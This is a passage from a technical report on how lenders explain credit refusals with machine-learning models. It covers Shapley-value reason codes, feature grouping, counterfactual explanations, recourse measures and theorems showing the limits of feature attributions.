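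Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the cut-off. A notice is supposed to show applicants where they fell short of qualifying, and an average over very safe borrowers doesn't show this well. Nair and colleagues' own example supports the point, though they don't use it that way. Their model gave one applicant a 29.4% chance of default, against a cut-off of 25%. The reference profile they chose had a 1.6% chance. The two differed by 3.24 in log-odds, and the method attributed 59% of that gap to a short credit history and 36% to credit inquiries. But the applicant had missed the cut-off by only 0.22, so about 93% of the gap was the difference between a borderline pass and a very safe borrower.

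A reference point near the cut-off also has disadvantages. Nair and colleagues considered comparing each applicant with the closest passing profile, but noted that the position of the cut-off in the model is itself an estimate, and that a different comparison for each person could be hard to explain to customers. Their method works with any reference point. Lenders normally don't disclose their choice in the notice, so applicants learn that a factor counted against them but not what they were compared with.

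### When factors count only in combination

The Wells Fargo researchers' procedure groups related features, such as several measures of late payment, into factors and then computes a baseline Shapley value for each factor. The bank later filed a patent application for the procedure. Shanklin and colleagues use an invented applicant to show how the procedure can go wrong when it ranks factors that interact.

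A short credit history and high utilisation together raise this applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Delinquency adds 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The reference profile has none of these problems.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds from correcting this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
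| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

The Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each interacting factor. A notice with room for two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either of the omitted factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones. If the high utilisation were a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. A notice with four reasons would include all four factors here, but in the wrong order for someone deciding what to correct first. In a model with more factors, the interacting pair could easily be left off a list of four as well.

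An alternative is to rank factors by the last column, which records the fall when each factor is changed alone. Zest AI's *Model Explainability—Re-explained* (2025), a white paper from a company that sells credit models, describes a similar method, "drop one," and rejects it because it cannot account for interactions. In the example, the single-factor effects add up to 13.5, although all four factors together raised the log-odds by only 9.5, because the method counts the joint effect twice.

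Shanklin and colleagues also describe the opposite case, where the one-at-a-time method misses an effect. Suppose the model imposes a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are bad for an applicant. Correcting one factor leaves the penalty in place because of the other, so the method attributes the penalty to neither. A lender using this method could leave the two factors that triggered the model's largest penalty off its list of reasons.

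Shapley values do credit both. If the penalty is 4, whichever factor switches first adds 4 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 2. But these are the same values as in the first example, where the penalty required both factors. An applicant in the first example can remove the whole penalty by correcting either factor, while one in the second has to correct both. Shapley values alone do not distinguish the two situations, and a letter that lists the factors without numbers reveals even less.

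Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a replacement rule. Dividing the joint effect makes sense if "principal reasons" are the factors most responsible for the score, but ranking by single changes makes more sense if the notice should direct people to errors and possible improvements. Regulation B leaves "principal" undefined, so a lender that uses Shapley values has to justify ranking by shares of responsibility even though one purpose of the notice is to help people correct their records.

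### Grouping features under reason codes

A machine-learning model may use dozens of versions of the same information, such as late payments over 30 days, 90 days and a year. Lenders usually compute a contribution for each feature and then add up those under the same reason code. FinRegLab gives this example of a refused applicant, with positive values counting against them:

| Feature | Shapley value | Reason code |
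|---|---|---|
| Bank card delinquencies, last 30 days | 0.2 | Recent card delinquencies |
| Retail card delinquencies, last 30 days | 0.2 | Recent card delinquencies |
| Bank card delinquencies, last 90 days | 0.15 | Recent card delinquencies |
| Retail card delinquencies, last 90 days | 0.15 | Recent card delinquencies |
| Revolving utilisation today | 0.1 | Utilisation too high |
| Average revolving utilisation, last 6 months | 0.1 | Utilisation too high |
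| Total unsecured credit outstanding | 0.1 | Unsecured balances too high |
| Bankruptcies, last 5 years | 0.1 | Recent bankruptcies |

Without grouping, all four reasons in the letter would be about card delinquencies. Grouping combines the delinquencies into one reason with a total of 0.7, followed by utilisation at 0.2 and the other two at 0.1 each. The applicant learns about three more problems but no longer sees which type of card or which period the late payments came from.

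FinRegLab considers it valid to add the Shapley values within a group of features because the values keep their meaning when summed. The group totals do still add up to the whole difference in score, but a group's total is not generally the value it would receive if all its features switched together. Jullum and colleagues prove that the two match if the groups are statistically independent and the model adds up their effects. Groups of credit features are rarely independent, and complex models often combine their effects in other ways.

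Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, construct a case in which the late-payment features' combined share depends on how the lender records the same facts. The lender could store one count of payments under three months late and another of longer ones, or it could store the total and the number of longer ones. Both formats contain the same information, and the model gives every applicant the same score either way. An extreme applicant might have 40 long-overdue payments and a bad value on a third feature, either of which alone would make default almost certain. In the first format, baseline Shapley attributes half of the increase in risk to the late-payment features and half to the third feature. In the second, the late-payment features together get two thirds, because they now appear as two separate sufficient causes. Switching all the late-payment features together gives them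 half in both formats.

The difference also appears in Nair and colleagues' results for a second applicant, whose predicted chance of default was 85.8%. The three separate delinquency values add up to 4.55 in log-odds, while treating delinquency as one factor gives 4.48. The value for credit age changed more, rising from 1.57 to 1.79, even though it was a single feature in both calculations. Grouping some features can therefore change the contribution of a feature outside the group.

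Some lenders have begun using Owen values, which deal with this problem by building the groups into the calculation. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) describes how Owen values divide the credit first among groups and then among the features within each group. Each group's total is the same as if its features had switched together, and the lender can still see each feature's share.

None of these methods determines which features belong together, and lenders disagree about how broad the groups should be. Those who favour broad groups want to avoid filling the letter with versions of one problem. Related features also tend to divide an effect between them, so an important problem can look minor when each feature is examined separately. Those who favour narrow groups worry that broad labels hide what the model scored. An applicant who has never had a mortgage could immediately spot an error in "90-day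 delinquencies on mortgage loans", but would find "Recent delinquencies on credit accounts" harder to dispute. However, FinRegLab notes that the narrower wording might lead some people to pay their mortgage at the expense of other debts, even though serious lateness on those debts would hurt their score just as much.

Some lenders start by looking for correlated features to group, though they agree that correlation alone doesn't justify a group. Two correlated features can come from different records, which the applicant would have to correct with different organisations.

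Broad groups can also change which problems the letter lists. Suppose card balances raise an applicant's log-odds by 0.5, while the balance on a car loan lowers them by 0.4. A single code for "balances" totals 0.1 and may not make the list, although card balances could be the applicant's biggest problem. Twenty features that contribute 0.05 each add up to 1.0 under one code, which might outrank a bankruptcy that contributes 0.8. Regulation B forbids a lender from leaving out a principal reason, but whether the lender has done so depends on whether "factor" means a single feature or the group.

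### Cutting the list and choosing the words

Once the lender has sorted the totals, it keeps the top four or five factors and discards the numbers. In FinRegLab's example, card delinquencies count seven times as much as the bankruptcy, but each gets one line in the letter. The applicant can't tell whether the first factor left out was trivial or nearly tied with the last one listed. Many tools estimate Shapley values from samples, and too small a sample makes the values noisy, so noise may determine which of two nearly tied factors is listed.

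A list of adverse factors also omits those in the applicant's favour, so the applicant does not learn which strengths to preserve. For the applicant with the $30,809 card limit, delinquency contributed 1.87, more than the total gap of 1.76 against the random group, because other parts of the record partly offset it.

The final step is to turn each code into words. Some lenders replace technical terms such as "high credit utilization" with sentences like "You are using too much of your available credit." These sentences are easier to understand, but they also state a direction, which can be wrong.

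The risk is greatest with non-monotonic features, where a higher value raises the score in part of the range and lowers it in another. A model may treat a person with very little credit as risky because there is little history to judge, and a person with a great deal of credit as risky because they may be overextended. Credit use can work the same way, with the lowest risk in the middle. Two applicants, one using none of their card limit and the other using 95%, could then have the same feature at the top of their lists. The reason "credit usage too high" would be false for the first applicant, while "credit usage" would be true for both but wouldn't tell either of them what to change.

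Lenders look for such features with partial dependence plots, which show the model's average prediction at each value of a feature. Because an average can hide differences between people, some lenders also plot a separate line for each applicant. If the plot is U-shaped, the lender can write two versions of the reason and send the one that matches the applicant's side of the curve. It can also add a second feature to capture the opposite trend, or constrain the model to a single direction, though that constraint may make the model's predictions less accurate. The letter doesn't have to state a direction, but any direction it states must be accurate.

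Features built from several pieces of information cause a similar difficulty. "Unacceptable debt-to-income ratio" could mean that the applicant has too much debt or too little income. FinRegLab suggests considering whether to name the part that mattered most. But when Sudjianto and Burakov switch balance, limit and utilisation together, the method gives one value for all three and does not show which of them the letter should name.

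The simulated applicant with the $30,809 card limit also shows that a neutral phrase can mislead. In the comparison with the random group, the age of the credit file was the second-largest factor in the refusal, contributing 0.40, although the oldest account was more than 24 years old. Sudjianto and Burakov had designed the simulation so that, among people using more than about 18% of their card limits, a newer file meant lower risk. A letter listing "length of credit history" would accurately name a factor that counted against this applicant, but most people would probably think it meant their history was too short.

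## Stating what change would have altered the decision

A counterfactual explanation tells applicants what change would have got them approved, which a ranked list of factors does not. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender that refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 a year but would have offered it had they earned £45,000. The CJEU suggested a similar kind of statement in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

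Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as one that gives the values that produced a score and other values that would have produced a different score if everything else had stayed the same. They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one later. People can do all three without understanding how a model with millions of parameters works.

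### Searching for the smallest change

Most refusals have many counterfactuals. An income of £1 million might also have secured the loan, but few applicants could use that information. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for the smallest change that works. Training a neural network means adjusting its weights until its outputs fit the data. They keep the weights fixed and adjust the applicant's data instead:

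min over x′, max over λ of: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, x′ is the altered version, f(x′) is the model's score for x′, and y′ is the target score. The squared term grows as the score gets further from the target, and d measures the distance between x and x′. λ sets the balance between these two terms. The program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and searches again until the score is close enough to the target.

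Like Integrated Gradients, this search needs a smooth model. For decision trees, *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) uses an integer optimisation program instead.

The result depends heavily on d, which has to compare unlike things such as dollars and months. Wachter and colleagues suggest this measure as a starting point:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The sum covers all the features. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median distance between people's values and the median value. Dividing by it makes a $5,000 change in income count for less when incomes vary widely. Adding absolute differences rather than squares tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

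The researchers tried several measures on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average (GPA) and their score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. The network predicted below-average grades for one Black student. Each measure gave a different "smallest" change that would raise the prediction to average:

| Distance measure | GPA | LSAT | Race |
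|---|---|---|---|
| (Student's real data) | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Squared differences, no scaling | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Squared differences, scaled by standard deviation | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| Absolute differences, scaled by MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

Without scaling, the search treats a one-point change in GPA the same as a one-point change in LSAT score, although GPAs span a much narrower range. It therefore produced a GPA of 5.3, which is impossible on the usual four-point scale. It also gave race fractional and negative values until the researchers restricted race to the two codes in the data.

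### One refusal with several equally close counterfactuals

Even with a sensible distance measure, the smallest change may not be unique. Suppose a lender gives 2 points for every $1,000 of annual income and 5 points for every three months in the current job, deducts 1 point for every $100 of card debt, and approves anyone with at least 50 points. An applicant with an income of $30,000, 12 months in the job and $4,000 of card debt scores 60 + 20 − 40 = 40. Earning $5,000 more, spending six more months in the job or owing $1,000 less would each add the missing 10 points. If the median absolute deviations are $10,000, 12 months and $2,000, each change is half the deviation for its factor, so a measure that scales by those deviations ranks all three equally.

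| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises to $35,000 | 50 | 5,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.5 |
| Time in job rises to 18 months | 50 | 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5 |
| Card debt falls to $3,000 | 50 | 1,000 ÷ 2,000 = 0.5 |

Nothing in the method favors any of these over the others. Mixtures, such as $2,500 more income and three more months in the job, also reach 50 points at a distance of 0.5. Wachter and colleagues start their search from several random points, and in this example the starting point could determine which feature the applicant hears about.

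Exact ties are probably unusual in practice, but lenders have plenty of counterfactuals to choose from. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) reports more than 100 different counterfactuals per person for a common type of black-box model. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) compares ten algorithms on one applicant from an Australian credit dataset and finds that their explanations vary widely. A lender can easily check that a counterfactual is valid, meaning that it changes the model's decision, but *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) says there are no clear guidelines for judging which one is better.

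### What a valid counterfactual establishes

A valid counterfactual gives one input for which the model makes a different decision. Anyone who can run the model can confirm this by entering the altered data. If only one feature was changed, the two results also prove that this feature affects the decision for this applicant, which a conditional Shapley value can't prove.

The applicant still doesn't know how the model treats other inputs. In the invented example, someone told only about income would not learn that card debt matters. An income of $35,000 with $5,000 of card debt would score 40, the same as before. The applicant also can't tell whether $34,000 or $40,000 would have been enough, unless the lender adds that the counterfactual is the smallest change that works and that more income never hurts. Researchers have proved that counterfactuals can be uninformative about how a complex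 model behaves elsewhere.

An auditor looking for discrimination could similarly miss it by relying on a few counterfactuals. In the final version of the law school test, both Black students' counterfactuals changed their race, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on it. The three white students' counterfactuals changed only the LSAT score, even though the same network made their predictions. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves a protected characteristic unchanged is not evidence that the characteristic was irrelevant. They expect large-scale statistical analysis to be better at finding systematic bias.

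### Four assumptions behind the advice

A counterfactual can accurately describe the model and still be bad advice. Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions that must hold before people can rely on a counterfactual, and argue that principal reasons depend on similar assumptions.

The advice assumes that changing a feature corresponds to something a person can do. "Increase your income" could mean changing jobs or waiting for a raise, and both also affect time in the job. If the applicant above moves to a job paying $35,000, the extra income adds 10 points but the lost time in the job subtracts 20, so the score falls to 30. If the applicant stays, a raise of $2,500 after three months is enough, which is half the increase given in the explanation. Treating features separately can also produce nonsensical advice. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (2020) gives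 an example in which a method recommends fewer payments that are 30 to 59 days late but more that are 60 to 89 days late.

Wachter and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest changing related variables, such as income and career, together. They don't require a causal model of how the variables affect each other, because an accurate one is hard to build and explain. They also point out that people can use counterfactuals to look for errors in their data, and that treating features separately makes more sense for that purpose. Correcting a wrongly recorded income, for example, does not change how long someone has been in their job.

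Counterfactual methods also assume that the training data can put different features on a single scale. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the job, and another whose data make it $10,000. The invented lender above uses the $10,000 scale. On the $5,000 scale, the same raise would have a distance of 1, so income would no longer appear in the explanation as one of the closest changes, even with an identical scoring rule. Neither scale reflects how much effort or time this applicant would need to get a raise, which varies from person to person.

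Choosing the features that are easiest to change would make the advice more practical, but it could hide the main reason for the decision. Barocas and colleagues warn that applicants might believe they controlled the outcome when it had largely depended on a characteristic like race.

The lender also has to treat its decision as separate from the rest of the applicant's life. Someone who wants a new job for its better health insurance would lose out by staying in their current job to increase their length of employment. A higher income would help in many other ways, so it might be worth pursuing even if another change would secure the loan more easily. The lender rarely knows enough to weigh these effects.

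The last assumption is that the model is stable and monotonic and has only two possible outcomes. Lenders regularly retrain their models, so an applicant who follows the advice may face a different model by the time they reapply. Wachter and colleagues suggest that lenders could keep using the old model for that person, or promise by contract to approve them if they meet the stated terms within a set period.

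Jabbari's experiments studied predictive multiplicity, where similarly accurate models decide the same person's case differently. Jabbari trained 24 linear models on a German credit dataset and looked at people whom at least half of them rejected. With a limit on the total size of the change to a person's details, an average of 92.5% of the models would approve a given person after some change chosen for that model, but only 57.2% of people had a single change that satisfied all 24. With a limit two and a half times as large, Jabbari's method found such a change for 99.7%. Successive versions of a lender's model may differ more or less than these 24 did, but the results suggest that a change of model can easily invalidate advice aimed at barely passing.

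If a model is not monotonic, a change that helps an applicant can hurt them when taken too far. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a model that favours people with two to four years in their job but not those with five or more. An applicant who takes too long over the other changes could reach five years and lose that advantage. A loan decision is also not always a yes or no, since the lender sets an interest rate. An explanation might describe how to qualify for an expensive loan when a careful borrower would accept only a cheap one, and the two could require quite different changes.

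### The lender as judge of the applicant's interests

The lender usually has to choose among the possible counterfactuals. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox because explanations are supposed to respect people's autonomy, yet the lender ends up judging what is best for the applicant. To judge well, the lender would have to know about the applicant's health, family and plans, and collecting that information would invade the applicant's privacy. A lender could also choose in its own interest, for instance by explaining how to qualify at the interest rate that earns it the most.

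Some applicants might accept the intrusion in return for tailored advice, much as people tell their lawyers private things. But lenders, unlike lawyers, generally have no legal duty to act in their clients' interests. Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring a similar duty for organisations that give these explanations, and say these organisations should at least disclose how they generate the explanations.

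Another option is to let applicants choose. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals, and Credit Karma's online simulator lets people try out changes to their credit score. However, with enough of these answers, someone could reconstruct the model, so Barocas and colleagues doubt that lenders worried about copying or gaming would allow much exploration.

### How often the listed factors could help

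Researchers use "recourse" to mean a change that a person can make to get a different decision later. A lender could give an accurate list of reasons that offers no recourse, for example, when the main reason is age. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) call these "reasons without recourse" and measure how common they are.

Their responsiveness score is the share of possible changes to one feature that would lead to approval:

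μⱼ(x) = Pr( f(x + a) = approval | a ∈ Aⱼ(x) )

The set Aⱼ(x) contains every change a that the applicant with data x could make through feature j, including unavoidable side effects. For example, an applicant who builds a longer account history also gets older. To compute the score, the researchers write down rules about what can change, list every profile the applicant could reach, run the model on each one and count the approvals. If a feature can take too many values to list, they use a random sample.

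In one illustration, a model refuses a 24-year-old applicant with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it.

Cheon and colleagues used three public datasets: 5,842 home-equity credit applications released by the scoring company FICO, 1,000 German credit records, and 120,268 borrowers from the Give Me Some Credit competition. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and an XGBoost model (gradient-boosted trees) on each dataset. They gave every refused applicant the four top-ranked features from SHAP or LIME. The table shows the SHAP results as percentages of refused applicants.

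| Dataset and model | No route to approval | One feature could be enough | SHAP list has no such feature | Same, after removing features nobody can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO, logistic regression | 22.2 | 41.0 | 77.3 | 70.3 |
| FICO, XGBoost | 53.1 | 25.3 | 82.3 | 79.6 |
| German, logistic regression | 7.4 | 74.2 | 100.0 | 65.1 |
| German, XGBoost | 11.8 | 68.2 | 99.1 | 67.3 |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 15.6 | 72.4 | 46.8 | 33.1 |
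| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 11.5 | 76.0 | 43.3 | 30.6 |

The applicants missing from the first two columns of figures needed to change at least two features together. For these two types of model, LIME's lists contained no useful feature for 41.8% to 100% of applicants.

The ranking method is only part of the problem. With logistic regression on the FICO data, no single change could have helped 59% of refused applicants, whatever the list contained. SHAP named a useful feature for 22.7%, just over half of those it could have helped. On the German data, SHAP helped almost nobody, although most people had a useful feature available. Switching from logistic regression to XGBoost on the FICO data also more than doubled the share of people with no route to approval.

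The figures also depend on what the researchers assumed people could change. On the German data, they treated the size and length of the loan as fixed, although a real applicant could often ask for a smaller or shorter one. This probably makes SHAP look worse. But they ruled out only changes that their basic rules made impossible, and real applicants face many more obstacles. The test also changes one feature at a time, so it misses cases where two listed factors would alter the decision only if changed together.

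Cheon and colleagues propose listing the most responsive features instead, and withholding the usual explanation from people who could not be helped by any single change. This would be useful as an addition to a US refusal notice but risky as a replacement, because a lender must give the principal reasons even to applicants who can do nothing about them.

A responsive feature can still mislead if the letter doesn't say how to change it. The researchers repeated the test with XGBoost on the third dataset, keeping exact values for features such as income. One applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66%, rejected them at 55%, and approved them again below about 50%. Another applicant had a monthly income of 4,100, and the only income change that would have gained approval was a drop of at least 581. Barocas and colleagues had thought it unrealistic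 that an actual credit model would learn, or be allowed to learn, such a relationship. A lender could prevent it by constraining the model, but the experiment shows that it can arise without a constraint. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME lists contained a responsive feature that worked consistently beyond some threshold and had to move in the direction most people would expect.

### Decisions that no change would alter

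*Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to changes in several features at once. The tester samples profiles that a person could reach and checks whether the share that gets the desired result falls below a chosen level. If none of 29 random profiles gets that result, for example, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of the possible changes would work.

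Researchers applied the test to a model that predicts whether people leaving prison in New York State will be rearrested within three years. Of the people predicted to be rearrested, 17.3% had what the researchers call a fixed prediction, one that fewer than 1% of the permitted changes would alter. The permitted changes included clearing the person's criminal history. When the researchers allowed age at release and a record of drug abuse to change, most of these predictions were no longer fixed, which suggests that the model relied on those features more than on criminal history.

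Such a test covers only the people in the data. Even if a lender finds a route to approval for every past applicant, the next applicant may not have one. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) therefore searches whole ranges of possible profiles for regions where everyone's prediction is fixed.

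## What can and cannot be inferred from an explanation

An applicant who receives an accurate explanation will usually try to infer more from it, such as whether a smaller card balance would help next time. An auditor may want to infer how the model would treat a similar applicant. Both inferences depend on the scores the model would give to other data. Researchers have proved that many explanations support no conclusion about those scores unless the reader also knows something about the general shape of the model. The proofs assume that the lender is honest and calculates its explanations exactly, so more accurate software or greater honesty would not remove the problem.

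### One attribution, three models

Suppose a lender's model uses a single feature, the share of an applicant's card limit in use, to give each applicant a risk score from 0 to 1. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.6. The table shows three invented models the lender might use. A fifth of applicants fall into each band of card use.

| Model | 0–19% | 20–39% | 40–59% | 60–79% | 80–100% | Average |
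|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Falling | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Peaked | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Someone using 50% of their card limit scores 0.7 under all three models, so the lender refuses them. Because each model has only one feature, that feature's Shapley value, measured against all applicants, is this person's score minus the average score, or 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2. The attribution is the same for all three models, and a refusal letter would list card use in each case.

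But the applicant needs different advice under each model. Under the rising model, cutting card use to 30% lowers the score to 0.1 and secures the loan. Under the falling model, the same step raises the score to 0.8, and only borrowing more would help. Under the peaked model, moving one band in either direction lowers the score to 0.5, which is low enough to get the loan.

The attribution is correct every time, but it depends only on the curve's height at the applicant's value and its average height, which don't determine whether the curve is rising or falling at that point. Integrated Gradients has the same limit because, with one feature, it reduces to the applicant's score minus the reference profile's score.

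When a model uses several features, their Shapley values may not show how much changing each feature would change the score. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider a model that multiplies its features together, where the features are independent and each averages zero. Every feature gets an equal share of the score, whatever its value. If an applicant's three values are 1, 2 and 5, the score is 10 and each feature gets about 3.3. Raising the first value by 1 doubles the score to 20, while raising the last by 1 increases it only to 12.

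### Why no way of reading an attribution always beats guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a general theorem about this kind of ambiguity. The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties, which Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both have.

The first property is completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to the gap between the applicant and the reference group:

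φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − average of f over the reference group

The other is linearity, which means that if a model is the sum of two simpler models, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions in those two. The proof needs this for models that add up a separate curve for each feature. In these models, each feature gets exactly the attribution its own curve would get alone.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader's question as a hypothesis test, a choice between two claims based on limited evidence. In the card example, the claims could be "using slightly more of the limit raises this applicant's risk score" and "it does not". The reader chooses between them by applying a rule to the attribution. The rule can be as sophisticated as the reader likes, and it can involve chance, such as a coin toss.

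Two numbers measure how good the rule is. Sensitivity is the probability that it answers "raises" when that is true, and specificity is the probability that it answers "does not" when that is true. Both refer to the worst case, the model on which the rule does least well. A reader who ignored the attribution and said "raises" 70% of the time would have a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Any such guesser's two numbers add up to 1. The theorem shows that a reader who uses the attribution can do no better:

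specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

This is because the rising and falling models both produce +0.2, so the rule must output "raises" with the same probability, p, for both. That output is right for the rising model and wrong for the falling one, so sensitivity is at most p and specificity is at most 1 − p. Their sum is therefore at most 1.

The general result requires a pair like this for any applicant and any two kinds of behaviour near that applicant's data. For one feature, one can take two curves that have the desired shapes near the applicant's value and the same height at that value, then raise or lower one of them further away until their averages match. By completeness, both curves get the same attribution. For several features, one can build such a pair for each feature and add up the curves to form two models. By linearity, every number in the explanation is the same for both models,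 even though they respond differently to small changes in the applicant's data.

The argument also applies to other questions an auditor might ask, such as whether small changes in a suspicious feature matter at all for this applicant. A curve that is flat around the applicant's value can also have an attribution of +0.2, if it lies 0.2 above its average there.

The theorem depends on four assumptions:

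- The attribution method is complete and linear. This leaves out counterfactual explanations, among others.
- The reader can't rule out the models that the proof constructs. Curves made of straight segments are enough, and common neural networks can produce those.
- The question concerns changes close to the applicant's data, and the reference group extends beyond that region. Otherwise there would be no room to adjust the average.
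- The reader sees the attribution but can't run the model on other data.

It is also a worst-case result. It shows that every rule fails on some models, but not that attributions usually mislead. The rule "positive means that more is worse" might be right for most of the models that lenders use. Bilodeau and colleagues also analyse an average case, but only for simple polynomials.

Dropping the last assumption makes the most difference. Anyone who could run the lender's model at 30% and 70% card use could immediately tell which of the three models it was. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated queries can settle such questions if there is a limit on how steeply the model's output can change, since that limit rules out a sharp spike between two queried points. A lender can run these queries in moments, but an applicant usually has to rely on the explanation.

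### When an explanation counts as informative

A reader who doesn't care about the slope at one point might still hope to learn something about the model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask whether an explanation reveals anything about how the model treats other people. Their framework also covers counterfactuals and other methods that the previous theorem leaves out.

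It begins with F, the set of all models that the reader considers possible. The applicant's score narrows this set, and the explanation may narrow it again:

F_predict = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) }

F_explain = { g in F_predict : g gives the same explanation at x₀ as f }

Here f is the lender's actual model and x₀ is the applicant's data. Suppose the reader knows that the lender uses either one of the three models in the table or a flat model that gives everyone a score of 0.7. A score of 0.7 fits all four models, but an attribution of +0.2 rules out the flat model, whose attribution would be zero.

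Eliminating a few models isn't enough for an explanation to count as informative, because they might differ from the remaining ones only in ways that affect nobody. Günther and colleagues therefore imagine drawing a random sample S of other applicants and listing every combination of scores that these people could have. The explanation is informative if, with some probability above zero, it shortens that list:

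Pr( F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S ) > 0

In the example with four models, the attribution passes this test. It rules out a score of 0.7 for someone using 10% of their limit, which was possible before the reader saw the attribution. But if the reader considers every possible curve, the attribution rules out no scores for the sampled applicants, because the curve can always rise or fall in the gaps between them to produce the right average.

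An explanation can be faithful to the model without being informative. One that only repeats the applicant's score is faithful but adds nothing. The gradient, which measures how fast the score changes with each feature at the applicant's exact data, is a less obvious example. For a decision tree, it is almost always zero because the score is flat except where it jumps. Learning that it is zero rules out trees with a jump at exactly this applicant's values. But a tree with the jump very slightly to one side remains possible, and it can produce the same scores for everyone in the sample as the tree ruled out.

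The next table gives the main results. An anchor is a rule that covers the applicant, such as "late payments above 3 and income below $40,000", together with the share of people it covers who get the same decision.

| Explanation | Uninformative when the model could be | Becomes informative when |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function, even one with a limit on its slope | The slope has a limit and also changes at a limited rate |
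| SHAP values (interventional) | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with some exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a known maximum depth, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree has a known maximum depth; or the slope has a limit and the lender reports the counterfactual's score |
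| Closest counterfactual | (Informative for all of these) | |

The negative results all rely on the fact that a very flexible model can satisfy the explanation in a tiny part of the input space and do anything elsewhere. For a gradient, that part is a region around the applicant that contains nobody from the sample. SHAP values depend on more of the model, namely its average score and its scores for every profile that shares at least one exact feature value with the applicant. But a deep enough tree can put each sampled person in a box so small that it contains no such profile, and then give that person any score without changing the applicant's SHAP values.

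The closest counterfactual avoids this problem because no smaller change would reverse the decision, so everyone closer to the applicant than the counterfactual gets the same decision. Similarly, if an anchor has no exceptions, everyone who meets its rule gets the same decision. Günther and colleagues note that practical programs for finding counterfactuals use search shortcuts, so they can't guarantee that the one they find is the closest.

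SHAP values are uninformative even for additive models if each feature's curve can be a tree of any depth. They recover exactly how far each curve lies above or below its average, but only at the applicant's value. Similarly, the number of points the scorecard applicant lost for a recent delinquency isn't enough to work out how many they would have lost for an older one. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP values are informative if the model is constant within the cells of a known grid, much like a scorecard with published ranges.

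Correlated features can invalidate inferences from an explanation. In one proof, two features always have the same value. Interventional SHAP values still depend partly on the model's scores for combinations in which the two differ, although no real applicant has such a combination. For models on a grid with an average score of zero, changing those unused scores can produce any SHAP values that other models in the class can have, without changing any real applicant's score.

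A refusal letter contains only part of the SHAP values behind it, so if the values are uninformative, the letter is too. The reader can still conclude that the model uses each listed feature, since interventional SHAP values are zero for unused features. But the model might use a feature only for a combination of values that no other applicant has.

Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, provided that, for anchors, the rules do not overlap. These results only cover what a reader can rule out with certainty. An auditor who has 10,000 consistent explanations and thinks that erratic models are unlikely may reasonably treat those explanations as evidence. Günther and colleagues leave a version based on probability to future work.

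Günther and colleagues' positive results are also weaker than the word "informative" suggests. A tree three levels deep has at most eight endpoints, or leaves, each with its own score. Before any explanation, eight refused people, including the applicant, could all have different scores. A counterfactual shows that at least one leaf leads to approval, so refused people can have at most seven different scores. This technically narrows the possibilities, but it would not help anyone get a loan. Günther and colleagues call their condition necessary but by no means sufficient for a useful explanation.

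### Helpful advice can't always change smoothly

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that giving similar people similar explanations, as readers often expect, can conflict with giving them useful advice.

An explanation method is robust if tiny changes in a person's data produce only tiny changes in the explanation. It is recourse sensitive if, whenever a person can reach their goal by a change within their means, the explanation points towards a change that works. If several changes work, the explanation may point towards any of them. A theorem shows that for any goal of a broad class, there are continuous models for which no method has both properties. The theorem doesn't assume completeness or linearity, so it covers LIME and counterfactuals as well as Shapley values.

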